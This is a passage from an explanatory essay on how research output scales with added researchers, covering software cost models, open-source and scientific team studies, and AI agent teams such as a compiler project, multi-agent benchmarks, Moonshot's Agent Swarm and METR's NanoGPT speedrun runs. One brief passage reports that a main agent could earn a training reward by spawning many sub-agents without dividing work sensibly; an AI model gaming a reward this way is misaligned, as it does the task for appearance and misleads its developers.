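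He considers 1.81 years the minimum for this program, because some tasks must wait for others. QSM, Putnam's company, says every project has such a minimum, no matter how many people work on it. Therefore, 32 times the staff would not halve a two-year schedule. The exponent of 0.2 applies only until the schedule reaches the minimum, after which adding people does not shorten it further.

Putnam compared different projects, not the same program written at different speeds. He found that people wrote fewer lines of code each on projects with a high ratio of effort to the square of duration. But a program that is hard to write may need more people and also yield fewer lines per person, and Putnam himself calls this ratio the "difficulty" of the system. If some of the low productivity came from hard problems rather than crowded teams, the estimate of 0.2 is too low.

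The result also depends heavily on the curve Putnam fitted, in which productivity falls in proportion to difficulty^(2/3). With difficulty^(1/2), the same derivation would give λ = 1/3, and matching a doubling of speed would take 8 times the staff instead of 32.

A rival model suggests much smaller losses. In 1981, the software engineer Barry Boehm published the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which estimates the effort and time for a program from its size. For fairly small teams working on familiar problems, its basic version is

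effort = 2.4 × size^1.05

time = 2.5 × effort^0.38

Size is in thousands of lines, effort in person-months and time in months. A program of 32,000 lines takes 91 person-months over 14 months, an average of 6.6 people. A program ten times as long takes 1,025 person-months over 35 months, or about 29 people. The larger team has 4.5 times the staff and writes 4 times as many lines a month, so monthly output grows as team size to the power 0.92. For software that has to meet strict hardware and other constraints, Boehm's powers are 1.20 for size and 0.32 for effort, and the exponent on team size falls to 0.75.

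Boehm's larger team writes a larger program and takes two and a half times as long, rather than finishing the same program sooner. Putnam's 0.2 applies to shortening a task, or delivering the same thing sooner, while Boehm's 0.92 applies to widening it, or taking on more work with more people. Amdahl's fixed job and Gustafson's growing one differ in much the same way. A larger program has more parts that people can write separately, and the longer schedule leaves time for the steps that must follow one another.

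Putnam's own figures show the same difference. At the minimum schedule, a program of 77,000 lines takes about 16 people 1.63 years, and one of 120,000 lines takes about 23 people 1.97 years. The second team has 46% more people and writes 29% more lines a year, so the exponent is about 0.67. Most of the gap between 0.2 and 0.92 therefore exists because the exponents measure different things, rather than because the two models conflict.

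Company records are also consistent with a high exponent for widening. Gut and Goldman describe a study in which Lavazza and colleagues analysed an industry database and, in most cases, found no statistically clear gain or loss from size. But more than half of the records were too poor to use, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

Progress in AI software probably involves both shortening and widening. In a forecast of when software will reach a given level, that level is a fixed goal, but researchers may reach it through many separate improvements that different people can work on at the same time.

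### Open-source teams

Open-source software projects keep detailed records of who changed what and when. The projects rarely have a fixed goal, so these records are evidence about widening a task rather than finishing it sooner. Studies of them disagree about whether the exponent relating output to team size is above or below 1.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, examined 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of active developers with the number of changes they made. On average, the number of changes grew as the number of active developers raised to the power of about 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied the changes by about 2.5.

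There are two proposed explanations. One person's change may prompt someone else to fix a fault in it or build on it. A larger group is also more likely to include someone exceptionally productive, and in many projects a few people do much of the work. The second effect would disappear if all researchers were equally able, as the definition of λ requires.

Counting only people who were active in the same five days can also produce an exponent above 1 by itself. Suppose a project always has ten members. In a quiet week, three of them make one change each, and in the week before a release, all ten make three changes each. The number of active developers rises 3.3-fold and output rises tenfold, which gives an exponent of about 1.9 even though the team hasn't grown.

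Gut and Goldman describe a study by Ingo Scholtes and colleagues that found the opposite. In all 58 of its projects, output grew proportionally less than team size. Scholtes's group measured output over seven days but counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. Someone who contributed briefly in January would therefore still have counted in the summer, which can make a large team look unproductive. However, the group also found decreasing returns when it left out people who had contributed only once.

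The two groups at first attributed their disagreement to the projects they had chosen. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette argued that the gains from adding people hold only up to about 30 to 50 developers, and Scholtes's group had chosen projects with more than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other's projects. With Sornette's method, 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects showed more than proportional growth, while with Scholtes's method, 130 of Sornette's 159 projects showed less than proportional growth. The choice of method therefore mattered more than the choice of projects.

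They also found a flaw in each method. Sornette's group had left out estimates that weren't statistically significant, which removed many of the low ones. Including them reduced the average exponent by about 15%, though most projects still showed more than proportional growth. Scholtes's group had included the first months of each project, when a small team may upload a lot of code it wrote earlier. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of Sornette's projects with more than proportional growth from 29 of 159 to 65 of 150. With both corrections, the two methods still gave very different results.

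The most useful estimate comes from *Big Data = Big Insights?* by Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022). They chose 201 projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that teams of all sizes from 2 to 1,711 people were well represented. They measured team size and output over the same 42-week periods, long enough to smooth out busy weeks, and left out the largest and smallest changes. Doubling a team reduced output per person by 22% to 30%, depending on the measure of output. Total output therefore rose by 40% to 56%, which implies an exponent on team size of about 0.49 to 0.64.

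This range holds constant how many colleagues' code each person edits and how much of the editing is of other people's code. Both can change as a team grows, so the full effect of adding people could be larger or smaller. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the differences in productivity. Output is also measured by code changed rather than progress made, so two people who write the same function both count as productive. This measure biases the exponent upwards, while casual volunteers who join large projects and do very little bias it downwards.

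### What the Manhattan Project could and could not speed up

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, took about three and a half years. There is no ordinary-sized version to compare it with, but Levin and Maas give rough figures for a crash programme of this kind. They imagine 10 to 100 times the resources of existing large projects cutting a task of a decade or more to a few years, as the Manhattan Project did. If ten years shrink to three and a half, λ would be between about 0.23 and 0.46. This range is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the figures are round numbers and include spending on factories as well as scientists.

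The extra resources saved time by letting the programme try several approaches before anyone knew which would work. According to Scherer, the authorities initially backed five ways of producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb and took four of them to production. In May 1942, each was expected to cost about $100 million. The apparent ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, separating uranium in centrifuges seemed one of the two best methods, but it proved too difficult, and the authorities cancelled the plant in November 1942. A programme that relied on centrifuges alone would have lost almost a year. The other favourite, gaseous diffusion, and a third method, electromagnetic separation, together supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

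However many physicists the Los Alamos laboratory hired, it couldn't test plutonium from a reactor until a reactor had made some. The laboratory had planned a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another, much like the uranium bomb. In 1944, tests on the first reactor samples showed that such a bomb would start to react too early and fizzle. But some of the physicists had already begun work on implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives, so the laboratory could move its staff to that design, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

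## Do larger scientific fields advance faster?

Researchers in a scientific field can work on many different questions, so doubling the number of biologists might come closer to doubling progress than doubling the staff of one project would. But a result only helps people who hear about it, and nobody can read everything a large field publishes. People in a large field also don't always know who else is working on their question.

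### Where the citations go

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. The papers came from the Web of Science, a database that sorts them into 241 subjects. Chu and Evans measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year, then looked at which papers the new ones cited.

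In larger fields, a few well-known papers received more of the citations. Electrical and electronic engineering is one example:

| New papers a year | Citations going to the top 1% of papers | Citations going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also kept their places for longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers with their ranking a year later. The correlation between the two was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. A new paper in a large field was less likely ever to join the most-cited 0.1%. Among papers from 1980 that did, the typical one took about nine years in a small field and less than a year in the largest fields. Chu and Evans conclude that papers in large fields rarely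 become well known gradually through readers finding them in other papers' reference lists.

They attribute this to limited attention. Someone who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only 0.2% of one that publishes 100,000. Overloaded readers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors tie their work to famous papers and avoid ideas that don't fit. Also, when many new ideas arrive at once, none may get enough attention to spread through the whole field.

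The citation habits of individual authors support this explanation. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans tracked individual electrical engineers as their field grew. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to papers in the top 1%. The size of the field when the author first published mattered far less, so the pattern doesn't come only from newer authors with different training.

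However, a larger field also has more readers. If researchers and papers both double, each paper is still read as many times on average, but reaching everybody with any one paper is harder. This matters much more for an idea that the whole field needs than for a measurement that only fifty specialists will ever use. Chu and Evans allow that progress may now happen in specialities too small for their data to show, though they note that the Web of Science subjects correspond closely to real journals and departments.

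Citations also measure attention rather than progress. A 1976 paper describing a way to measure small quantities of protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. Researchers cite it when they use the method, so its citations don't show how quickly they are making discoveries. Chu and Evans say it would be hard to call the field stagnant. They still suspect that large fields are missing better lines of research, and cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen, though growing difficulty alone could explain that.

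Crowding may do less harm where people can easily check whether a new idea works. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), finds its hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can test for itself, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR, both of which spread rapidly.

A field's age could also explain part of the pattern. A young field may try many directions, settle on a productive one and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans can't rule this out, but they find that size still matters after accounting for calendar year and lasting differences between subjects. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the correlation between one year's ranking and the next by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add 0.18, compared with 0.49 in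 the simple comparison, so well over half of the apparent effect of size disappears. Citation counts may explain some of the rest. If the leading papers in a large field get hundreds of citations a year instead of a handful, chance will change their order less.

### Small teams and large teams

Extra researchers can start new teams or join existing ones, and the choice may affect what kind of work they do. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and found that small teams tended to introduce new ideas, while large teams tended to develop existing ones. John Walsh, who studies the sociology of science, told The Conversation that the difference appears even between teams of one and ten people. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science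 and tech* (2019), Evans recommends funding many small, largely separate efforts, though he expects most to fail.

Wu and colleagues judge how disruptive a paper is by whether later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on. AcaWiki's summary of the study gives the formula:

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. A paper that completely replaces earlier work has a D of 1, and one that people always cite along with earlier work has a negative D.

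The formula is sensitive to what authors put in their reference lists. Suppose i is 60 and j and k are both 20, so D is 0.4. If the authors had also cited a famous paper that 3,000 other later papers cite, k would be 3,020 and D would fall to 0.013, though the discovery would be the same. If more than 20 of the 60 papers also cited the famous paper, D would be negative. Missing data can inflate D instead. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, j and k are 0, and any citation gives the paper a D of 1.

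If large teams write longer reference lists, that alone will make them seem less disruptive. The same problem affects Chu and Evans's results, which apply this measure to whole fields. They found that 49% of papers had a positive D in fields with 1,000 new papers a year, but only 13% did in fields with 100,000. Authors in large fields cite famous papers more often, which itself lowers D, so the fall in D is partly another measure of the concentration of citations.

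Even a perfect measure of disruption wouldn't show whether team size was the cause, because people choose a team to suit the problem. A precise measurement of a known particle may require hundreds of physicists, while a theorist with a strange idea may need nobody else. Splitting the large team into small ones wouldn't necessarily make its members more original. Developing an existing idea is also progress, and is often what makes the idea useful. Above all, the study compares ways of organising researchers, whereas λ describes the effect of having more of them.

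Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, argues that AI has opposing effects on team size, because it lets a laboratory take on more work but also does some of the work that team members used to do. He followed 2,279 heads of research groups through 36,186 preprints up to the end of 2025 and found no detectable link between their work's exposure to AI and how many authors their papers had. He thinks it was too early to expect one, since researchers took up coding agents mainly from late 2025. In his model, teams in the most easily automated fields grow until about 2028 and then shrink, if adoption is eventually complete.

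Fourie's model also has diminishing returns, because a laboratory's leader has limited attention to divide among projects. Output is proportional to the amount of research work raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.8, a range he assumes rather than estimates. He also cites a 2026 article in *Nature* by Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists who adopt AI publish more and lead projects earlier. According to the article's title, AI tools also "contract science's focus". If researchers with AI concentrate on fewer questions, they will probably duplicate each other's work more often.

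### How often researchers duplicate each other's work

Historians have long known that scientists often make the same discovery independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. Their examples include the steamboat, for which five different inventors each had supporters who gave him sole credit. Robert Merton, who founded the sociology of science, collected 264 cases in 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that the historical record holds thousands, and that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the phenomenon itself. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him suggesting that all discoveries are in principle multiple,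 so the ones made only once need explaining.

These lists show that duplication happens, but not how often, because nobody counted the discoveries that had only one discoverer. They also include cases that have nothing to do with working in parallel. Many of the physicist Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and others later made them again. One fast researcher working through the same questions could lose results the same way if nobody kept the notes.

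Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measure how often teams duplicate each other's work in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. Journals require scientists to upload each new structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The database usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until the paper appears. Another team that uploads the same or a very similar protein during that time can't have copied the result from the database. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the data, or just under 5%. One team came first in each race, so the other 1,668 projects, or 2.5% of the total, repeated a result that another team was about to publish.

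The true rate must be higher, because these races include only projects that both teams finished, and a team that learns of a rival's result halfway through may give up. Hill and Stein could identify some of these earlier losses because most teams report when they collected their X-ray data. In the sample with usable dates, 1,778 projects lost to a rival after collecting data but before uploading a structure, compared with 979 that lost after uploading one. If the same ratio holds for all the projects, about 7% of them came second. This figure still excludes teams that abandoned the work before uploading anything.

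A project that comes second can still have value. In 2013, teams in Irvine, California, and Leiden, in the Netherlands, uploaded structures of the same protein complex a week apart. The Leiden team reported that the two structures were essentially identical, so each team had confirmed the other's result. The structure also became public two months sooner than it would have if the Leiden team had worked alone. In general, the losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, which suggests that other scientists still found it useful.

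Teams that lost earlier could change their plans. They took 1.4 years longer to release their results than teams that lost later, but they included more structures in their papers and wrote more about what the proteins do. They were more likely to use a technique that starts from a similar known structure, which suggests that the winner's result helped them. Some of their work was therefore new, though they had still spent months or years on a question that another team answered first.

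Competition can reduce progress even when no one is beaten to publication. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, who then rush and do lower-quality work. The structural biologists they surveyed overestimated the risk, putting the chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted a paper at 27%, when it was about 3%. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped*, teams working on the most contested proteins uploaded their findings two months sooner than teams working on less important ones.

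Visible duplication alone would have only a small effect on λ. In the simple model where researchers choose equally good questions at random, λ is about 0.97 if 2.5% of projects repeat others and about 0.93 if 7% do. It falls to 0.6 only if about 35% of projects are repeats. So if λ is that low in structural biology, either most duplication is hidden or most of the loss has other causes. Duplication could be less common in other fields, because structural biologists are unusually secretive and each protein has one right answer. For example, two economists who study the same minimum wage may use different methods and data, and learn different things.

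### Can extra researchers slow a field down?

Chu and Evans warn that growth may hold back fundamental progress in the largest fields. If extra researchers really did slow a field down, λ would be below 0. But they report falling shares of disruptive papers, and a falling share of a growing total can still be a growing number. They count a paper as highly disruptive if its D is among the top 5% of all papers. The last column multiplies their shares by the size of the field:

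| New papers a year | Highly disruptive share | Highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Even by this measure, larger fields produce more new ideas, but their output grows much more slowly than their size. The number of highly disruptive papers grows as field size to the power 0.61 over the first tenfold increase in size and 0.22 over the second.

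The figures 0.61 and 0.22 compare papers with papers, so they are not estimates of λ, which relates progress to the number of researchers. If the same people each published twice as many papers and read no more than before, the field would look twice as large and each paper would get less attention on average, even though nobody had joined the field. The comparison also includes fields of different ages, so some of the decline could be due to research becoming harder as a field ages.

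The evidence from fields still favours a λ between 0 and 1, because duplicated projects, rushed work and scarce attention all reduce what an extra researcher contributes. To estimate λ, economists would need a field that gained researchers for reasons unrelated to its prospects, and a measure of progress that doesn't depend on citations, such as crop yields.

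## Do AI researchers work in parallel better or worse than people?

AI agents are language models that carry out long tasks using tools such as web browsers and code editors. Anyone who can pay for the computing can choose how many to run, whereas economists can't double the number of biologists at random to see what happens. Experiments that vary the number of agents would also measure the λ that matters for automated research. It may differ from the human λ, because copies of an AI model avoid some of the problems of a growing workforce and make others worse.

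### What copies do better

In human data, less able recruits and rising pay both bias estimates of λ downwards. Copies of a model are all equally able, and adding more doesn't push up salaries, so these estimates may be too low for AI.

This is the main argument for expecting a milder penalty for AI. It justifies raising estimates that come from budgets or headcounts, but not estimates that already correct for pay and ability. It also doesn't apply to duplicated work or steps that must follow one another.

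Copies also need much less training. A new copy starts with everything the model learned before its release, so nobody has to spend two months teaching it the basics. But it has no memory of what the other copies have done since. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a February 2026 project in which 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. Each agent began its working session with no memory of the project and spent a significant part of the session working out where things stood. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes for their successors. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, so the team went through many short inductions, whereas a human team would have had a few long ones.

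Copies of an AI researcher within one company have no careers to protect, so they needn't hide results from each other to win credit. Trammell adds that they presumably won't leave to start a competitor, and that in some growth models this would help technology a great deal. Rival companies would still keep secrets from each other, so five of them could each pay for the same discovery.

Large groups of people can save training time by specialising, but copies of an AI model gain nothing this way because each copy has all the model's skills from the start. Having all these skills makes each copy more productive, but it also removes a reason for λ to be high.

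### Copies tend to have the same ideas

Trammell considers the lack of variety among today's AI systems a severe limitation, because all copies of a model share the same biases. This has two effects, only one of which lowers λ.

Blind spots shared by all copies of an AI researcher limit the gains both from running more copies and from running them faster. If no copy can think of a certain method, neither a thousand copies nor one copy running a thousand times as fast will find it. Among people, adding researchers has an advantage over speeding up the existing ones because it also adds viewpoints, but adding copies of an AI does not.

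The other effect is duplication. A fast researcher remembers which ideas have failed, but copies working in parallel may all try the same idea. Suppose there are 100 possible approaches to a problem. Twenty people who each pick one at random cover about 18 of them, and 40 people cover about 33, or 82% more. If copies of a model instead choose one of the same five favourites half the time and pick at random among the other 95 otherwise, 20 copies cover about 14 approaches and 40 cover about 23, or 65% more.

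A coordinator with a list of the 100 approaches could prevent this loss by giving each copy a different one. Avoiding duplication is much harder when the agents have to think of the approaches themselves, as they usually do in research.

Using several different models should help too, but the evidence so far is weak. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 mixed teams on finding information on the web. Those with a central coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Those without a coordinator scored 2 points higher than such teams, largely because of their stronger member. However, the test's questions have known answers, so it may undervalue variety in research, where nobody knows which approach will work.

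Kim and colleagues also report that the agents' work overlapped heavily, with redundancy scores from 0.41 to 0.50, depending on the kind of team. They describe this score in one place as the share of subtasks that more than one agent did and in another as the average similarity of the agents' outputs, so it is unclear how much work the agents repeated.

Trammell expects the problem to be temporary. Developers can change a neural network far more easily than anyone can change a brain, so they could train copies differently or let them learn from different experiences. He thinks AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones.

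### Sixteen agents and one bug

The compiler project shows how quickly the value of extra agents can change. It lasted two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. No agent was in charge, so each chose its own next task and claimed it by creating a small text file. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored the code made the second one pick another.

At first the work was easy to divide, because large collections of compiler tests already existed and each agent could fix a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent picked a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

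Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, a single very large program. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini found that having 16 agents didn't help. The system of claiming tasks couldn't help either, because there was only one task to claim.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler. His new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel ran, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the agent moved some of them to GCC and tried again until it found the fault. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those required another method.

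The new test is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, because it let the project use 16 agents where it had been able to use only one. But it relied on a finished version of what the agents were trying to build. Researchers looking for a new drug or a better way to train AI have no correct answer to compare their attempts with.

A person also had to work out how to divide the work. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other parts of the agents' environment. In Liang's model of AI-assisted work, this kind of specifying and checking is serial, so adding agents can't shorten it. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini had to add stricter automatic checks.

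Compilers are also a well-understood subject. Chris Lattner, a compiler expert whose review Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*, found the result closer to a competent textbook implementation than to an experimental research compiler, so the project is better evidence about parallel engineering than about parallel research. It can't be used to estimate λ, because Carlini didn't repeat it with 8 or 32 agents.

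### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In most comparisons, the teams had at most four agents. The study tested four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and pooled their answers, agents that debated with each other, agents under a coordinator, and agents that had a coordinator and also debated. The table gives average success rates.

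| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents. One agent can read the news and regulatory decisions about a merger while a second reads company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. A single agent did these tasks one after another and didn't do any of them in enough depth.

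The Minecraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team under a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, while the others used up effort on messages.

Other differences in the table are less certain. In the software-repair and command-line tests, each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems, so a single result could easily be off by 20 percentage points. A team also has less room to improve on a single agent that already does well. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the problems. Teams may still be useful as models improve, because researchers generally work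 on problems that nobody has solved yet.

Agents that worked separately did worst on average, solving 37% of tasks compared with 47% for a single agent. Nobody compared their answers, so one agent's mistake went straight into the final result. Teams that debated or had a coordinator did about as well overall as single agents.

These results can't give a value for λ, because Kim and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed amount of work, whereas λ describes the effect of adding workers. They tried to give every team the same total reasoning budget as a single agent, so each agent in a team of four could do less work than one on its own. The budgets also don't seem to have been equal in practice, since teams with a coordinator succeeded nearly as often as single agents but had fewer than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes).

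A separate test compared one, three, five, seven and nine agents using two of Google's models. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored highest with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores of teams that debated peaked with fewer agents. The test counted correct answers, not how soon the agents found them, so it doesn't show which team size made the fastest progress.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, that teams took. The number rises roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. The curve predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. Ten agents is well beyond the team sizes used to fit the curve, and a large organisation would not have every agent talk to every other one. But the curve suggests that communication can take a lot of work even when agents are easy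 to copy. Agents write to each other in ordinary language, and each message takes up some of the reader's limited attention. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might one day share their internal calculations directly.

### How much time a swarm saves

Speed was the main aim of Agent Swarm, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a main agent that splits a task among sub-agents, which then work at the same time. Moonshot measures the length of a task by its critical path:

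critical steps = sum over all stages of (the main agent's steps + the slowest sub-agent's steps)

Suppose the main agent takes one step to divide a search among ten sub-agents and one more to combine their findings. The sub-agents take 120 steps in total, and the slowest takes 20. The task then has 22 critical steps, compared with about 120 for an agent working alone. Adding ten more sub-agents reduces the number of critical steps only if they take over some of the slowest one's work.

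Models don't divide work well without practice. During training, the main agent tended to do all the work itself, so Moonshot rewarded it for creating sub-agents. An agent can earn that reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so Moonshot also rewarded it for subtasks its sub-agents completed. By the end of training, Moonshot had phased out both rewards and counted only the final result. If such training keeps improving, it could raise the number of AI researchers that a project can use.

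On WideSearch, a test that requires gathering many separate facts, the swarm reached a target score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its advantage grew with higher targets. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose almost fourfold. The swarm's time rose about 2.7-fold by the figures in *Kimi K2.5*, although the paper describes it as nearly constant.

The speed-up can't be used to estimate λ either, because the main agent decides how many sub-agents to create and the report doesn't give the number. A 4.5-fold speed-up would be excellent for five agents but poor for 100. Moonshot's Kimi website describes a search that used 100 sub-agents, each covering a different kind of YouTube channel, but that task is about as easy to divide as a task can be.

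Agent Swarm also gave better answers, mostly because it overcame a weakness of single agents, which do worse when they have too much text to keep track of. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, a single agent scored 60.6% and the swarm 78.4%. But a single agent that cleared its memory whenever it became too full scored 74.9%, so most of the gain was possible without multiple agents.

Moonshot's evidence comes from its own tests. In an internal one, according to the Kimi website, the swarm cut running time by 80%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the company hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. Moonshot also claims on the website that the swarm's structure avoids groupthink. Sub-agents with separate memories can't persuade each other of a mistake, but they are all versions of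 the same model, so they may each make the same mistake independently.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports how token use changes with the number of agents on the same kind of task, developing web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, while the total rose throughout. The study measures cost, so its optimum of eight isn't necessarily the fastest team. If every agent produced tokens at the same steady rate from start to finish, tokens per agent would be proportional to the time the project took, and having more than eight agents would slow it down. But agents may spend time waiting for each other, and a token count can include text they read as well as text they write.

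### The NanoGPT speedrun

A better test would use a real research problem with a clear measure of progress, such as the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model, as fast as possible, to a set accuracy in predicting text that wasn't in its training data. Contestants can change almost anything about the training method, but they must all use eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record starts from the code of the previous one.

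In April 2026, METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, published a history of the contest. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Some of their ideas spread beyond the contest. Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, first appeared in the third record, and the developers of much larger models now use it.

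Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human. One of these agents found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged none of the four contributions to be deep, but many recent human ones weren't either. Nobody has published how many failed attempts came before these successes or how much people guided the agents, so we can learn little from the records about what agents can do alone.

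In July 2026, METR compared what people and agents achieve for the same money. Two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. From their answers and an AI model's estimates for the other records, METR concluded that each 1% improvement takes very roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. This cost hardly changed as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which suggests that the difficulty exponent, β, was close to 0 over that range, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider one. These figures don't measure λ, because METR adds up everyone's hours whether or not people worked at the same time.

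METR then ran six AI models on the problem, one at a time, starting from the 78th record. Each run lasted up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including the agent's experiments on 32 chips. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4%. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of those experiments.

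Both agents did better than people at first and then fell behind, Opus 4.8 after roughly $3,300 of spending and GPT-5.5 after $2,300. METR uses a comparison with picking apples to explain why running an agent several times on a small budget wouldn't simply add up the gains. An agent that can reach only certain kinds of apple soon runs out of them, and a second copy reaches for the same ones.

GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of which combined different values of the same few settings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lengthened the stretch of training after the scheduled end, even though they come from different companies. Their other improvements were mostly different, so combining the two runs might have gained more than either did alone.

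Running out of ideas isn't evidence of a low λ, because an agent twice as fast would find the same ideas in half the time and then stop too. To learn about λ, we would have to know whether two agents find those ideas twice as fast as one, but METR had each agent work alone.

### An experiment that would measure λ

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

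As Trammell notes, the experiment has to separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. Comparing total progress after a fixed time is not enough. In METR's runs, the better agents gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled. Suppose one agent gains 1.5% in five days and 1.8% in ten. If two agents gain 1.8% in five days, they have lost nothing by working in parallel, because they did as well as one agent with twice the time. But their gain is only 20% larger than the single agent's after five days, and treating that as the effect of doubling the workforce would give a λ of 0.26.

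It is safer to compare how long groups take to reach the same target, as with human projects. If 10 agents need ten days for a 2% improvement and 40 agents need five, the exponent is 0.5. Experimenters don't need faster agents, because running everything at double speed would halve the smaller group's time to five days. The smallest group must be able to reach the target.

They would also have to decide whether to add computing for experiments as they add agents. As with human data, λ looks too low if more agents share the same chips, and usually looks too high if each new agent gets its own. Running the experiment both ways would solve this, because the two measured exponents differ by 1 − α, the weight of computing.

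A test of how group size affects results has to give every agent the same model, tools and instructions, and the agents have to work at the same speed in large and small groups. Speed needs checking because a company's servers may respond more slowly when hundreds of agents use them at once. The method of coordination should also stay the same, because otherwise a good result for the largest group might come from better organisation.

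The agents must not already know the answers. When METR began some earlier runs from the 12th record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements and named one from a later record. If agents remember solutions, the first few will make most of the progress and the rest will seem useless. METR therefore used a much later starting point and checked that the models couldn't describe the records that followed.

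Luck is a bigger problem for large groups than for small ones, because training times vary slightly from run to run and a group that tests more changes has more chances of a lucky result. If luck typically moves a measured time by 0.3%, the best of ten useless changes will look about 0.5% faster and the best of 1,000 about 1% faster. Larger groups would then appear to make more progress even if nobody had found a real improvement. METR reran, at least 40 times each, all solutions reported as improvements, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished.

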